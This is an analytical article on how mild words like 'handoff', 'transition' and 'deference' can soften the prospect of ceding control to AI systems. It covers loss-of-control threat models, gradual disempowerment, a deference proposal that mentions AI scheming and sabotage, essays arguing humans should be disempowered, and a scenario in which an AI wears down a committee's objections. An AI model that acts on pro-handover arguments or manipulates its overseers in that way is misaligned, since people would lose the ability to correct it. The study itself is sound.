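# Euphemisms for ceding control to AI systems

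## What counts as a euphemism, and what ceding control means

People who discuss giving AI systems power over human affairs often use mild words for it, such as a handoff, a transition, or humans merging with machines. They may also call AI systems worthy successors or "mind children". Others call restraints on AI systems cages, slavery or lobotomy, which makes lifting the restraints sound humane. Critics say such wording makes people less resistant to losing control of their future. Many who use these words mean them sincerely and have arguments for what they describe. Psychology experiments offer some evidence on whether the critics are right, though none were designed around AI. Definitions matter too, because we can only judge whether a phrase softens an arrangement by comparing it with a plain description of that arrangement.

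Some descriptions of ceding control are plain. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, an essay for TIME, Marshall (2026) wrote of a point at which "key decision-making across global society could be transferred from humans to machines". Most of the vocabulary in this debate is softer.

### Euphemism, dysphemism and the term between them

The linguists Keith Allan and Kate Burridge (2006), in *Forbidden Words*, sort expressions for touchy subjects into three groups. A euphemism is a milder expression used in place of a more direct one, and a dysphemism is a harsher expression used in place of a more neutral one. They coined the word "orthophemism", from the Greek for straight or normal, for the neutral term. For example, *die* is an orthophemism, *pass away* is a euphemism and *croak* is a dysphemism. All three denote the same event but differ in connotation, meaning the associations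 a word picks up from the contexts in which people usually meet it. Allan (2012), in *X-phemism and creativity*, says that a euphemism directs attention away from the offensive side of a topic, while a dysphemism directs attention to it.

Which group a word belongs to depends on the context. Allan and Burridge imagine soldiers in a bar, where the coarse word for a toilet would offend nobody and the others would probably laugh at a man who said "loo". When they classify a word without giving a context, they assume a polite conversation between casual acquaintances.

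They also don't require the speaker to be dishonest. On their account, euphemisms come from "conscious or unconscious self-censoring", as speakers try to spare themselves or their hearers embarrassment. Burridge (2012), in *Euphemism and Language Change*, lists six functions of euphemisms, and only one, which she calls "underhand", is to disguise a topic and deceive. Her examples include the medical phrase "negative patient care outcome" for a death. Allan (2016), in *Pragmatics in language change and lexical creativity*, quotes the president of a Vermont company who in 1990 denied that the firm had laid off fifteen employees and called the event "a career-change opportunity". The phrase may have been literally true, but it omits who made the decision and whether the employees agreed to it. Talk about AI often omits the same two facts.

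Euphemisms tend to lose their softness over time. In *The Game of the Name* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker described a "euphemism treadmill", in which a mild term takes on the bad associations of what it names and people have to find a replacement. "Water closet" gave way to "toilet", then to "bathroom", "rest room" and "lavatory". Pinker concluded that a new name does not improve how people see the thing it names. Some euphemisms do last. Burridge notes that "pass away" has stayed polite since the fourteenth century, whereas "geriatric", a neutral word in the 1920s, had become contemptuous by the 1960s. A fixed list of soft words about AI would therefore go out of date, so a reader has to judge each phrase by its context and date.

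### From writing code to permanent rule

Ceding control here means letting AI systems make decisions that people can no longer effectively check or reverse. Much of what AI systems do today doesn't meet that definition. For example, a programmer who asks an agent (an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself) to write code doesn't choose each line, but can still read the result, test it and throw it away.

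*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that control is a matter of degree and depends on whose control is meant and at what level. In these terms, the programmer has lost control over the wording of the code but kept control over what the program is for. If the code piles up faster than anyone can read it, the programmer loses control at that higher level too. The same AI system can also leave a company's managers in control and its customers without any. The paper adds that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone may stop them from getting what they want.

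Further along the range, people follow advice they cannot check. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical country in which elections continue and politicians still formally make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is. An oversight board may need yet another AI system to examine a decision. The humans keep their formal authority but lose most of the practical ability to use it.

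People already cede control to AI in small ways in their private lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed the assistant their moral judgments or personal decisions. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships. Some users asked for romantic messages word for word and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

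Two features of this study limit what we can infer from it. The tool mostly rated the potential for harm, since the researchers could rarely see what users did next. Sharma and colleagues also do not treat deference as harmful in itself. They point out that someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but is not disempowered by that. They care about whether a person's beliefs are accurate and whether the person's judgments and actions still express their own values. Users also gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up at an above-average rate, which may reflect a wish to defer, so soft wording is not the only thing that could make people comfortable with giving up decisions.

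At the far end of the range, nobody can undo the arrangement. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a talk with someone who builds AI at a large company and who thought humanity would have only one option once superintelligence arrives, though he did not prefer it. Teslo paraphrases that option as permanent disempowerment under a "(hopefully benevolent) AI God". One remark by one unnamed person is weak evidence about the future, but it shows how far the range extends, from a discarded piece of code to a government that no later generation can remove.

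Researchers grade loss of control in a similar way. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) uses two scales: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. An event low on both is a "deviation". A "bounded" loss is severe but people can still interrupt it, and a "strict" loss is both severe and lasting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely such cases are.

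### Seizure, transfer and gradual disempowerment

People could reach the far end in different ways, which differ mainly in who decides. In a seizure of power, AI systems take control against the wishes of the people who oversee them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) classifies this as "active" loss of control. It calls the loss "passive" when people lose control by delegating important decisions, either under competitive pressure or because they strongly trust the systems.

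In a deliberate transfer, people give control to AI on purpose. Williams (2026), who criticizes the idea in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says its supporters want an all-powerful AI to have "ultimate control over the direction and future of our species". People can also lose control through a deliberate decision that was not meant to give it away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists a human choice to release highly agentic systems among the causes of lost control.

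Gradual disempowerment can happen without an attack or a decision to transfer control. Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies and states serve people fairly well today, for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people. Around 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output, so an economy that ignored human wants would have trouble running at all. States need people as taxpayers and soldiers.

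AI could remove that dependence. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that lets AI systems decide faster and more cheaply. A government that can tax the profits of automated firms has less need of its citizens, much as states that live on oil revenue answer less to theirs. The automated firms can then spend money to influence the rules that might have slowed them down. Each manager or minister makes a small decision that looks sensible, but together these decisions may leave people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which is how Kulveit and colleagues define disempowerment. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

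Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this story implausible because almost nobody in it fights back. He argues that its feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas people in real societies notice what is happening, form movements and sometimes reverse course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that pressure in one area spills into the next, so that a state trying to protect human workers would face companies using their growing wealth to change its policy. This is a good reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it does not establish that resistance would fail. Jedlička also stresses that people react more to their interpretation of a situation than to the situation itself. If he is right, the words used to describe gradual disempowerment could affect whether people oppose it.

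Whether a word is fair also depends on how control passes to AI systems. "Transition" suits a drift that nobody ordered. When a cabinet or a company board has made the decision, the word hides who decided. Using it for a seizure of power would be badly misleading.

### A test for euphemism

A phrase counts as a euphemism for ceding control if a plainer description of the same arrangement exists, the phrase hides or misstates the answer to at least one of the five questions below, and doing so makes the arrangement easier to accept.

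1. Who gives up control, and did they agree?
2. Who receives it?
3. Over which decisions?
4. Can people take it back?
5. What happens to people afterwards?

This definition is narrower than the linguists'. Allan and Burridge would call a word euphemistic for its tact alone, but a mild word that hides nothing does not count here. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, write of a "transition" to an economy dominated by AI, but they also explain what drives it, who loses influence and how badly it could end. A euphemism need not be intended to deceive. A speaker may choose a soft phrase out of courtesy or habit, or because colleagues use it, and still leave listeners without a fact they needed.

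Every short phrase leaves something out, so the third condition often decides whether a phrase counts as a euphemism. Marshall's sentence in TIME omits who would do the transferring, but the omission hardly makes the prospect more attractive. The third condition is also the hardest to establish, because it concerns how listeners react. (Soft wording may also affect speakers, through what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement.) Without evidence about a particular phrase, calling it a euphemism is a judgment about what its hearers would probably think if they knew more.

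Suppose a minister announces, "We will transition to AI governance." The sentence is invented, and so is the plan behind it, which a plain speaker could put like this:

"Over the next five years the cabinet will give AI systems the final say on taxes, welfare payments and policing. One private company will run the systems. The cabinet has agreed to this, but nobody has asked the voters. We will dismiss the officials who do this work now, so a later government would have no practical way to take back these decisions. You will keep your income and your vote, but your vote will no longer change policy in these areas."

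| Question | The minister's sentence | The restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives up control, and did they agree? | "We", which suggests everyone | The cabinet agreed; voters had no say |
| Who receives it? | "AI" | AI systems that one company runs |
| Over which decisions? | No answer | Taxes, welfare and policing |
| Can people take it back? | No answer | Not in practice |
| What happens to people afterwards? | No answer | They keep incomes and votes, but lose influence over these policies |

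The minister misstates the first answer, gives half of the second and omits the other three. "AI governance" is also confusing because it ordinarily means the rules that people make for AI, so a listener could think the government had promised to regulate the technology. The minister's sentence meets the first two conditions, and very probably the third, since many voters who would not object to a "transition" would object to their votes no longer having an effect.

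Whether a statement is a euphemism depends on the plan it describes as well as on its wording. Suppose the minister had said the same thing about software that schedules rubbish collection and that officials could switch off the next morning. The sentence would be just as vague, but it would not be a euphemism, because a full account would alarm nobody and the vague version makes a minor change sound bigger than it is.

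## Handoff, handover, transition and deference

The invented minister called the plan a "transition", a word voters would know from changes of government. "Handoff", "handover" and "deference" also have everyday uses, most of them reassuring. Nurses hand over to the next shift, and patients defer to surgeons. Someone who hears these words about AI may expect that, as in those cases, the giver is willing, the receiver is ready, both sides know the rules, and there is some way to reverse the change if things go wrong.

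### What people expect from a handover

Relay runners spend months practising the baton pass. The pass must happen within a set stretch of track, and a runner who drops the baton may pick it up. After a successful pass the first runner can't take the baton back, but this hardly matters, because the race is over within minutes.

In a hospital, the doctor going off duty tells the incoming doctor how ill each patient is, what still needs doing and what could go wrong. Many hospitals ask the incoming doctor to repeat the main points so that the two can catch any misunderstanding. The first doctor is often back the next day, and a senior colleague can step in before then.

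In a US presidential transition, the outgoing president's term ends at noon on 20 January whether or not the president accepts the election result. This is because the voters decide who receives the office, and they can choose again four years later.

Deference leaves authority with the person or body that defers. A patient who defers to a surgeon can still refuse the operation. From 1984, US courts deferred to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024, and the agencies could not stop it.

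A transfer of government decisions to AI could lack most of these conditions. In the minister's plan, the cabinet was willing, but the voters, who stood to lose most, had not agreed. A presidential transition would be comparable only if the outgoing president picked the successor and cancelled the election. Doctors on consecutive shifts have similar training, so each can judge the other's work. But people have most reason to hand decisions to an AI system when it outperforms them, and they would then struggle to tell whether it was deciding well. No constitution has rules for when such a transfer may happen or how it ends.

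"Transition" can hide who decided because, unlike "handoff", "handover" and "deference", it doesn't imply a giver or receiver. The essayist Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, writes of plans for "navigating the AI transition". One is a global pause on AI development, which he hopes would last for decades and which its supporters might extend indefinitely. Another is that, if the race between companies continues, the leading companies would use whatever lead they had for safety research and release superintelligence at the last possible moment.

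The phrase assumes that the AI transition will happen, although one of the plans, an indefinite pause, would prevent most of what people usually mean by the term. "Navigating" strengthens this assumption because it suggests that people can choose how to go through the transition but not whether to. Alexander's readers are unlikely to be misled, because he then explains who would do what under each plan. If a politician repeated the phrase without the plans, listeners would get only the impression that the change is coming anyway.

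### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposed in March 2026 that people distinguish two kinds of handoff. In a trust-handoff, people rely on AI systems that could seriously harm them, and trust the systems not to. In a decision-handoff, AI systems make the decisions, even if a person still formally approves them. Both kinds can be small or large. His large examples come from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of very fast AI progress that he co-wrote.

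| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-handoff | An AI agent writes most of a programmer's code. It could have planted security flaws that the programmer would miss. | Thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 help to secure the network they run on, advise the company's leaders and design their own successor. |
| Decision-handoff | A programmer gives the agent a goal and accepts nearly everything it suggests. | An AI system negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and a human committee approves it. |

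The committee in the last example has the authority to refuse, but its members have stopped objecting. Whenever they did object, the AI system patiently explained why they were wrong, and they ended up agreeing and feeling that they had wasted time.

Kokotajlo compares the two kinds of handoff to a nonprofit board choosing a chief executive. The board might worry that a candidate would lie, push rivals off the board and eventually become impossible to fire. Another candidate might be entirely honest and obey every order, but have such different values or such an appetite for risk that the board would regret the appointment. An AI system could likewise be trustworthy and still be a bad choice to run things. Conversely, people might keep making every decision while an AI system has the means to take over.

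The split is meant to block an evasion that is possible when one word covers both meanings. For example, a critic might say that a company plans to hand off to AI while the technology is still dangerous. The company replies that the AI systems will stay in the data centre and that a "human in the loop" will make the important decisions. That may be true, but the critic was worried about what the systems could do if they turned on people, so the two sides can go on arguing about different things.

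Kokotajlo does not oppose either kind of handoff in principle. He thinks the alternatives could be worse than a handoff in an arms race on the brink of war, and that AI systems might keep treaty promises that governments would break. He expects powerful people to hand off trust too early, while the risks are still high. He also expects them to hand off decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop who mostly slows things down.

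A critic of Kokotajlo's terms argued that a company's employees could wreck it if they all agreed to, yet nobody would say the shareholders had "handed off trust" to them, because the incentives against wrecking it are so strong. Kokotajlo said the comparison left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own proposal. The critic preferred to ask how much oversight people have, which checks and balances exist, and whether power lies with one AI system or with several that compete. This wording has the practical advantage of prompting people to look for particular safeguards, whereas "trust" sounds warm and describes an attitude.

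In the same discussion, another safety researcher suggested that handing off trust might also be called "giving up on control". Kokotajlo agreed that the two might be the same, except that people could give up on controlling an AI system too weak to hurt them. "Trust-handoff" is the milder phrase, but he uses it to warn people about a danger they might otherwise miss. His use of it therefore probably doesn't make the arrangement easier to accept, so it fails the last condition for a euphemism.

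### Deferring to AI systems inside a company

The researcher who suggested the plainer phrase also wrote *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a proposal from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The proposal uses "deferring" for something far larger than a patient's deference to a surgeon: letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their more capable successors and aligning them (making them pursue the goals people intend). The systems would also make strategic decisions and manage outside risks, including rival AI projects, foreign adversaries and terrorists. To gain time for safety work, they might coordinate with foreign adversaries or sabotage them, and few people would guess that "defer" could cover sabotage. The researcher has since equated this kind of deference with a decision-handoff of about 100%, at least for safety work at an AI company.

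Deference need not happen all at once. Humans could, for example, leave only safety research to the AI systems and keep strategy for themselves. Deference becomes full when people use and trust the systems for everything and no longer have control, meaning they would be in trouble if the systems turned out to be seeking power. Redwood Research expects a move to full deference once the early systems prove good enough, because human labour could soon be too slow to compete.

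The proposal presents this as a strategy for when time is short, and says that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. It advises deferring to systems only a little above the minimum ability needed to automate safety research and strategy, since smarter systems would be harder to align and more likely to scheme against people. Even these less capable systems might work more than thirty times as fast as humans.

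The proposal depends heavily on a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first systems may be imperfect but are good enough to make their successors better aligned and wiser, so that mistakes shrink from one generation to the next. Given a good start and a lead of about a month over rivals, the proposal's estimate of the chance of managing the risks is perhaps more than 90%, but this is one researcher's guess and assumes the hardest part has already gone well. According to the proposal, nobody knows how easy the basin is to reach, or even whether it exists.

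The proposal is fairly open on the five questions. It names who would receive control and over which decisions, and specifies that humans would keep long-run choices about values, such as how to govern the Earth. It gives less detail about who would give up control. The AI systems would remain "corrigible", or open to correction, to "some group of humans" or a human-run body, such as part of the US government. Everyone else would have to hope that this group acted in their interests.

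Corrigibility is supposed to let people take back control. A surgeon who ignored a patient's refusal would face the hospital and the courts, but under full deference, as the proposal defines it, people have no such backing. They could withdraw their deference only if the AI systems accepted the withdrawal. That may be enough if the systems are corrigible. If they are not, "defer" is the wrong word, because people can't defer to something they have no power to overrule.

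Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people in pursuit of their own goals, uses "handoff" for the automation of AI development inside companies, which has already begun. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Apollo's report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns of the risks. The report calls for the government to quickly learn much more about the situation through reports on how much of the relevant work companies have automated.

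One such measure already appears in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, where Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn (2026), writes that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The number comes from Anthropic, which relied on ratings by its own models and says that people supervised the work. A percentage like this shows how fast the work is moving to AI, but not whether staff could still catch a serious mistake or take the work back. Reports to government would be more useful if they covered that too.

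Outsiders have no vote on how a company automates its research, and normally nobody expects them to. Apollo's demand makes sense only because AI development is unusual. If AI systems design their successors, a flaw that the staff miss could end up in products that millions of people use. "Handoff" may be a stronger word than companies would choose, since they could call the same thing "automation" or "research acceleration" without alarming anyone.

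### One word for coding help and for government

Kokotajlo's table puts a programmer who accepts an agent's suggestions in the same row as a committee that lets an AI system settle relations with China. This grouping is reasonable because both cases raise the same questions about checking and trust. But it also means that a person can sincerely and sensibly agree to a handoff without having considered the most important kind, such as the committee's.

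Mowshowitz makes a related comparison in defence of Anthropic. A news report had said that some people at the company think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. He called this framing uncharitable, because people will of course leave some decisions to AI, and asked, "What do you think my Claude Code session is doing right now?" (Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.) He is right that "some decision-making power" covers a coding session. But he can close the session whenever he likes and has to fix any bad code himself, and neither would be true of an AI system that set a country's taxes.

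"Handoff" can mean delegating tasks to AI or ceding control to it. When Kokotajlo uses the word without further explanation, he means ceding control, but most people who use AI at work have only delegated tasks to it. Suppose a pollster asks office workers whether they are comfortable handing off tasks to AI, and most say yes, thinking of emails and spreadsheets. A newspaper reports that the public accepts "AI handoff", and a minister cites the report in support of a plan to let AI systems decide on welfare and policing. Nobody has lied, since people in the field use the word in each of these senses, but the workers never agreed to the minister's plan.

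The same ambiguity can make a handoff look inevitable. The critic who disliked "trust-handoff" worried about arguments that start with a bold claim, such as that humanity is bound to make a very risky handoff to superintelligence. When someone objects, the speaker falls back on a much weaker claim that is hard to deny, that in a fully automated economy the AI systems could take over if they all acted together. Once the listener accepts this, the speaker returns to the bold claim as if the listener had accepted that instead. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey. The critic added that people can do it without noticing.

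A speaker can avoid most of this by saying what the handoff covers and who can end it. For example, "We let Claude write the tests, and an engineer can throw them away" doesn't commit anyone to a larger handoff.

### The case that the words are honest

Someone who believes that people should choose to put AI systems in charge needs a word for that choice. "Takeover" is wrong because it implies force, "automation" is too weak, and "transition" leaves out the choice. "Handoff" implies that somebody gives control and somebody receives it, which invites the listener to ask who they are. People who fear the process, such as Kokotajlo and Apollo, also use the word in warnings, so it isn't always soothing.

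Some supporters also say what they mean without euphemism. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should make most high-stakes decisions, and that "the best future for humanity involves us being disempowered in some sense". The essay is a personal guest post from a stay at the research organization Forethought.

Bentham's Bulldog first argues that AI systems could make better decisions than people. Evolution did not design humans to be good, but developers can build AI systems with moral aims in mind, so the systems could be more virtuous. They could also be far more intelligent, and quick enough to cope when technology changes faster than human institutions can react. Nearly every past society committed grave wrongs that it failed to recognize, and it would be suspicious if ours were the exception. Bentham's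 Bulldog therefore wants systems that reflect on moral arguments and change their values in response, and fears systems that would permanently preserve the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century.

The essay sets demanding conditions for a handoff. There should be strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, and their preferences should be stable but open to good reasons. Professional philosophers could be asked whether the systems do philosophy better than the best humans. The systems should have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then spent a period as advisers while people still made the largest decisions. Only systems with vastly greater cognitive ability than humans should take over most decisions.

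To the objection that this would disenfranchise people, Bentham's Bulldog replies that almost all future beings with feelings are likely to be digital minds, whose interests human rule might ignore completely. Citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's figure that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, Bentham's Bulldog estimates that a handoff would benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a say, and also finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because of the decisions it produces.

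The numbers support the argument only if digital minds can have feelings, if they come to exist on that scale, and if AI systems would look after them better than people would. Someone who thinks people have a right to a say in how others rule them would also deny that good results for others are enough to override that right. But these are open disagreements about ethics and the future, and readers can have them because the essay states its conclusion so directly.

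The essay's comparisons are less reliable than its definitions. It calls representative democracy "a form of handoff", in which voters give power to politicians, but voters can remove politicians. One route the essay favours is granting political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they made nearly all decisions. Humans would still have votes but would lose whenever they disagreed with the majority. The essay's condition against "lock-in" doesn't solve this, because it requires the AI systems to be willing to change their minds but gives people no power to overrule them.

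A second comparison, with the way each generation leaves the world to the next, fits better here. The dead can't take their power back either, and hardly anyone thinks they should. So an irreversible handover is not always sinister. But irreversibility makes choosing the wrong receiver a worse mistake, and people have far more experience raising children than building superintelligence.

The essay is vaguest about how people would agree to cede control. It suggests that rival groups might strike a deal, or that people might gradually see how often humans are wrong and let AI systems decide. It also says this could happen naturally, without a deliberate choice, though probably with some definite steps along the way, such as giving AI systems control of the legal system. A compromise would leave humans in charge of the solar system and give AI systems the rest of the universe. Many people might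 accept that, but the essay does not say who would seek their agreement.

### Whether anyone could dismiss an AI government

Alexander has defended a version that stays closer to human interests. In *Against Against Handover*, an essay from October 2026, he separates handover from successionism, as the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports. A successionist thinks that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at their expense. A supporter of handover, in Alexander's sense, puts human interests first and thinks that aligned AI systems in positions of control might serve them best. He finds this plausible. (Critics have since made "handoverism" a term of reproach.)

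On this view, government is a service and should be judged by how well it is provided. The idea is somewhat persuasive, because few people want to inspect bridges or set interest rates themselves, and having public servants do it doesn't make them feel powerless. If an AI system did the work better, citizens might benefit considerably without losing any power they had ever used.

But a public servant can lose the job. This requires someone who has the right to dismiss the servant and can tell when the work is bad. Someone else must also be able to do the work, and the servant must be unable to stay on by force. The committee in Kokotajlo's treaty example has only the right to dismiss, since its members can no longer judge what the AI system does. The nonprofit board that finds it can't fire its chief executive can't even use that right.

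Parekh illustrates his article with five visions of handover, called "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". Most of the names come from human institutions with very different rules about dismissal.

A president has a fixed term, and a legislature can usually remove one early. If President Claude held office on the same terms, people would have the legal power to dismiss it. To use that power, they would also need election officials, judges and police who were not copies of Claude, and a replacement who could do the job. Voters can replace the members of a parliament, but the word "angels" suggests members so good that nobody would need to. If the members answered only to one another, they might prevent each other's misconduct, but humans could not remove any of them.

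A night-watchman state, in political philosophy, does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI system with that job would leave most decisions to humans, which is an advantage. It would also have to be stronger than anyone who might use force, including anyone who tried to remove it. "Kemalist" alludes to the Turkish army. The army saw itself as guardian of the secular republic that Kemal Atatürk founded, and it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. An AI system in that role might leave daily government to people for decades while keeping the power to overrule them.

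People can't dismiss a god, but by Parekh's account, a godlike AI system is the vision Alexander likes best, provided that it is benevolent. Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, quotes the instruction that Alexander would give such a system: "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." This wording makes the scope of the system's control almost fully explicit, but the comparison with a public servant no longer holds, because a public servant follows instructions and doesn't write them. A supporter could answer that a truly benevolent system would notice if people wanted the power to dismiss it and would arrange the universe accordingly, but people would then have that power only for as long as the system thought they should.

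Zhou objects that no system could deserve such authority. He thinks every person and society contains conflicting wills, so any permanent settlement leaves permanent losers, who are right to reject it. "I do not consent", he writes. His argument about conflicting wills is open to dispute, since a wise ruler might leave room for conflict. His point about consent is harder to answer, because whoever typed the instruction would be deciding for everyone else.

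Some people who expect a handoff think it might not be permanent. They talk of a "handback", in which AI systems return decisions to humans after a dangerous period. In one version, the systems would stick to modest goals and cautious methods, and would put off large choices such as expansion into space until they understood human values better. They might even slow technological progress, because they could negotiate agreements that humans had failed to reach. Meanwhile, people would answer the systems' questions about values and review their proposals. Supporters of the idea conclude that nobody should dismantle human institutions during a handoff.

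A handback is carried out by the AI systems themselves, so it is no substitute for a power to dismiss them. Keeping the institutions may not be enough either. Critics of the idea point out that officials who only review proposals lose the ability to produce their own, and that their reviews can still sound competent long afterwards. If the AI systems perform well, nothing will expose the loss. A government that wanted to be able to take its decisions back would have to keep paying people to practise making them, even when this looked most like a waste of money.

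## How "handover" became an accusation in late 2026

When Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *Types of handoff to AIs* in March 2026, "handoff" was a term safety researchers used among themselves, and he could classify its types without offending anyone. By late November, "handover", the form that critics prefer, had become an accusation. The chief executive of Anthropic was publicly denying that he wanted AI to govern people, and executives at rival companies were condemning the idea.

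### From "the handoff question" to "handoverism"

In October, Connor Williams argued under a neutral heading, "The handoff question", that support for a handoff was mainstream in effective altruism. The movement looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has a lot of influence in AI safety and at AI companies, especially Anthropic. By December, Williams was calling support for a handoff "handoverism".

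Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, gave the view a more hostile name in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. He said the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes more and more control of companies and governing bodies. He called this a "silent consensus" and said people share it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he added, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

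His case rested partly on the factual claim that people who held this view five or ten years ago would probably have expected AI as capable as today's to have put far more people out of work. He admitted that he could be wrong, and said that many basic principles of liberalism might have to go if companies run by AI began to beat human competitors.

The word "silent" makes Ball's charge hard to answer, because a silent member of the consensus would also deny sharing it. Mowshowitz reports that the safety researcher Jan Leike has disavowed the consensus, but under Ball's wording readers can't tell whether the disavowal is sincere. The word also doesn't fit open supporters such as Scott Alexander, who defended handover by name that same month.

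Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay on 11 November. The AI company employee she quotes, who saw no option left except rule by an AI God, told her this was "still much better" than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. She found that many people in the city shared his view. The handover she describes is supposed to be a happy ending, in which people live comfortably in a civilization they no longer direct. She asks what democracy would mean there, and when most of humanity would have consented. She insists that the belief is sincere and isn't marketing.

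Her essay has the earliest dated use of "handoverism" among the writers in this dispute, but she probably didn't coin the word, and it is unclear who did. She wrote that the view "is sometimes called" handoverism, which suggests that she had heard it from others. Nine days later, Parekh still described it as a new word circulating in Silicon Valley.

Teslo also estimated, according to Williams, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that the view is even more common inside the AI companies. This is one person's estimate, and its meaning depends on what counts as support. The employee she quotes said that permanent disempowerment was not the outcome he preferred. If he counts as a supporter, so does anyone who has given up hope of preventing it. Parekh's definition would include him because it covers the idea that humanity "will, or should" hand over control, while Williams's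 covers only people who think it should. Because the word has both meanings, a critic can use it to accuse someone of wanting an outcome he only expects, or even dreads.

The ending "-ism" makes such accusations easier because it turns the word for an event, whose likelihood people can discuss, into the word for a creed. A journalist can then ask whether a particular executive believes in handoverism.

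The word spread quickly. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought it to many more people in a post on X on 16 November. Teslo discussed it with the *New York Times*, saying that some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. On 18 November OpenAI published Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay version of the lecture, and noted that the views were his own. In an interview the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", as EconoTimes reported in *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

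Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. A word that frightened investors or voters away from Anthropic would have helped OpenAI, but the timing is weak evidence of a campaign because Ball had given his lecture four weeks earlier. Altman had also been saying since August that people should "deeply control the future", as TechRadar reported in *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*, though he was then worried about a few powerful companies controlling AI.

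### The Axios report and Amodei's denial

Until late November the critics had mostly avoided naming a company. That changed on 25 November, six days after Anthropic's listing, when the news site Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). Madison Mills wrote that a common belief at Anthropic is that people should "surrender some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. People familiar with discussions at the company told her that some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems rather than fight to keep it. She wrote that critics see this as a slippery slope to forfeiting free will.

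Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That month he also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. But Mills also included Amodei's statement that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, and a spokesperson's statement that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

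The executives Mills quotes against handover all work for Anthropic's competitors. Altman and Ball are at OpenAI, and Alexandr Wang leads AI at Meta. Mills calls the critics "top AI executives", which Mowshowitz thinks is largely code for a talking point that often comes from OpenAI.

The critics may also have been protecting the industry as a whole. Mills reports that some AI leaders fear that talk of turning over decisions will feed a political backlash. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible Democratic presidential candidate in 2028, told Axios that week that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Politicians have good reason to bring up handover, and an executive who privately favoured it would have good reason to keep quiet.

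Amodei replied on X the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and as writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He said the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from start to finish. Axios stood by its reporting. Amodei, too, has a commercial interest, because he heads a newly listed company whose customers and regulators might dislike what Mills described.

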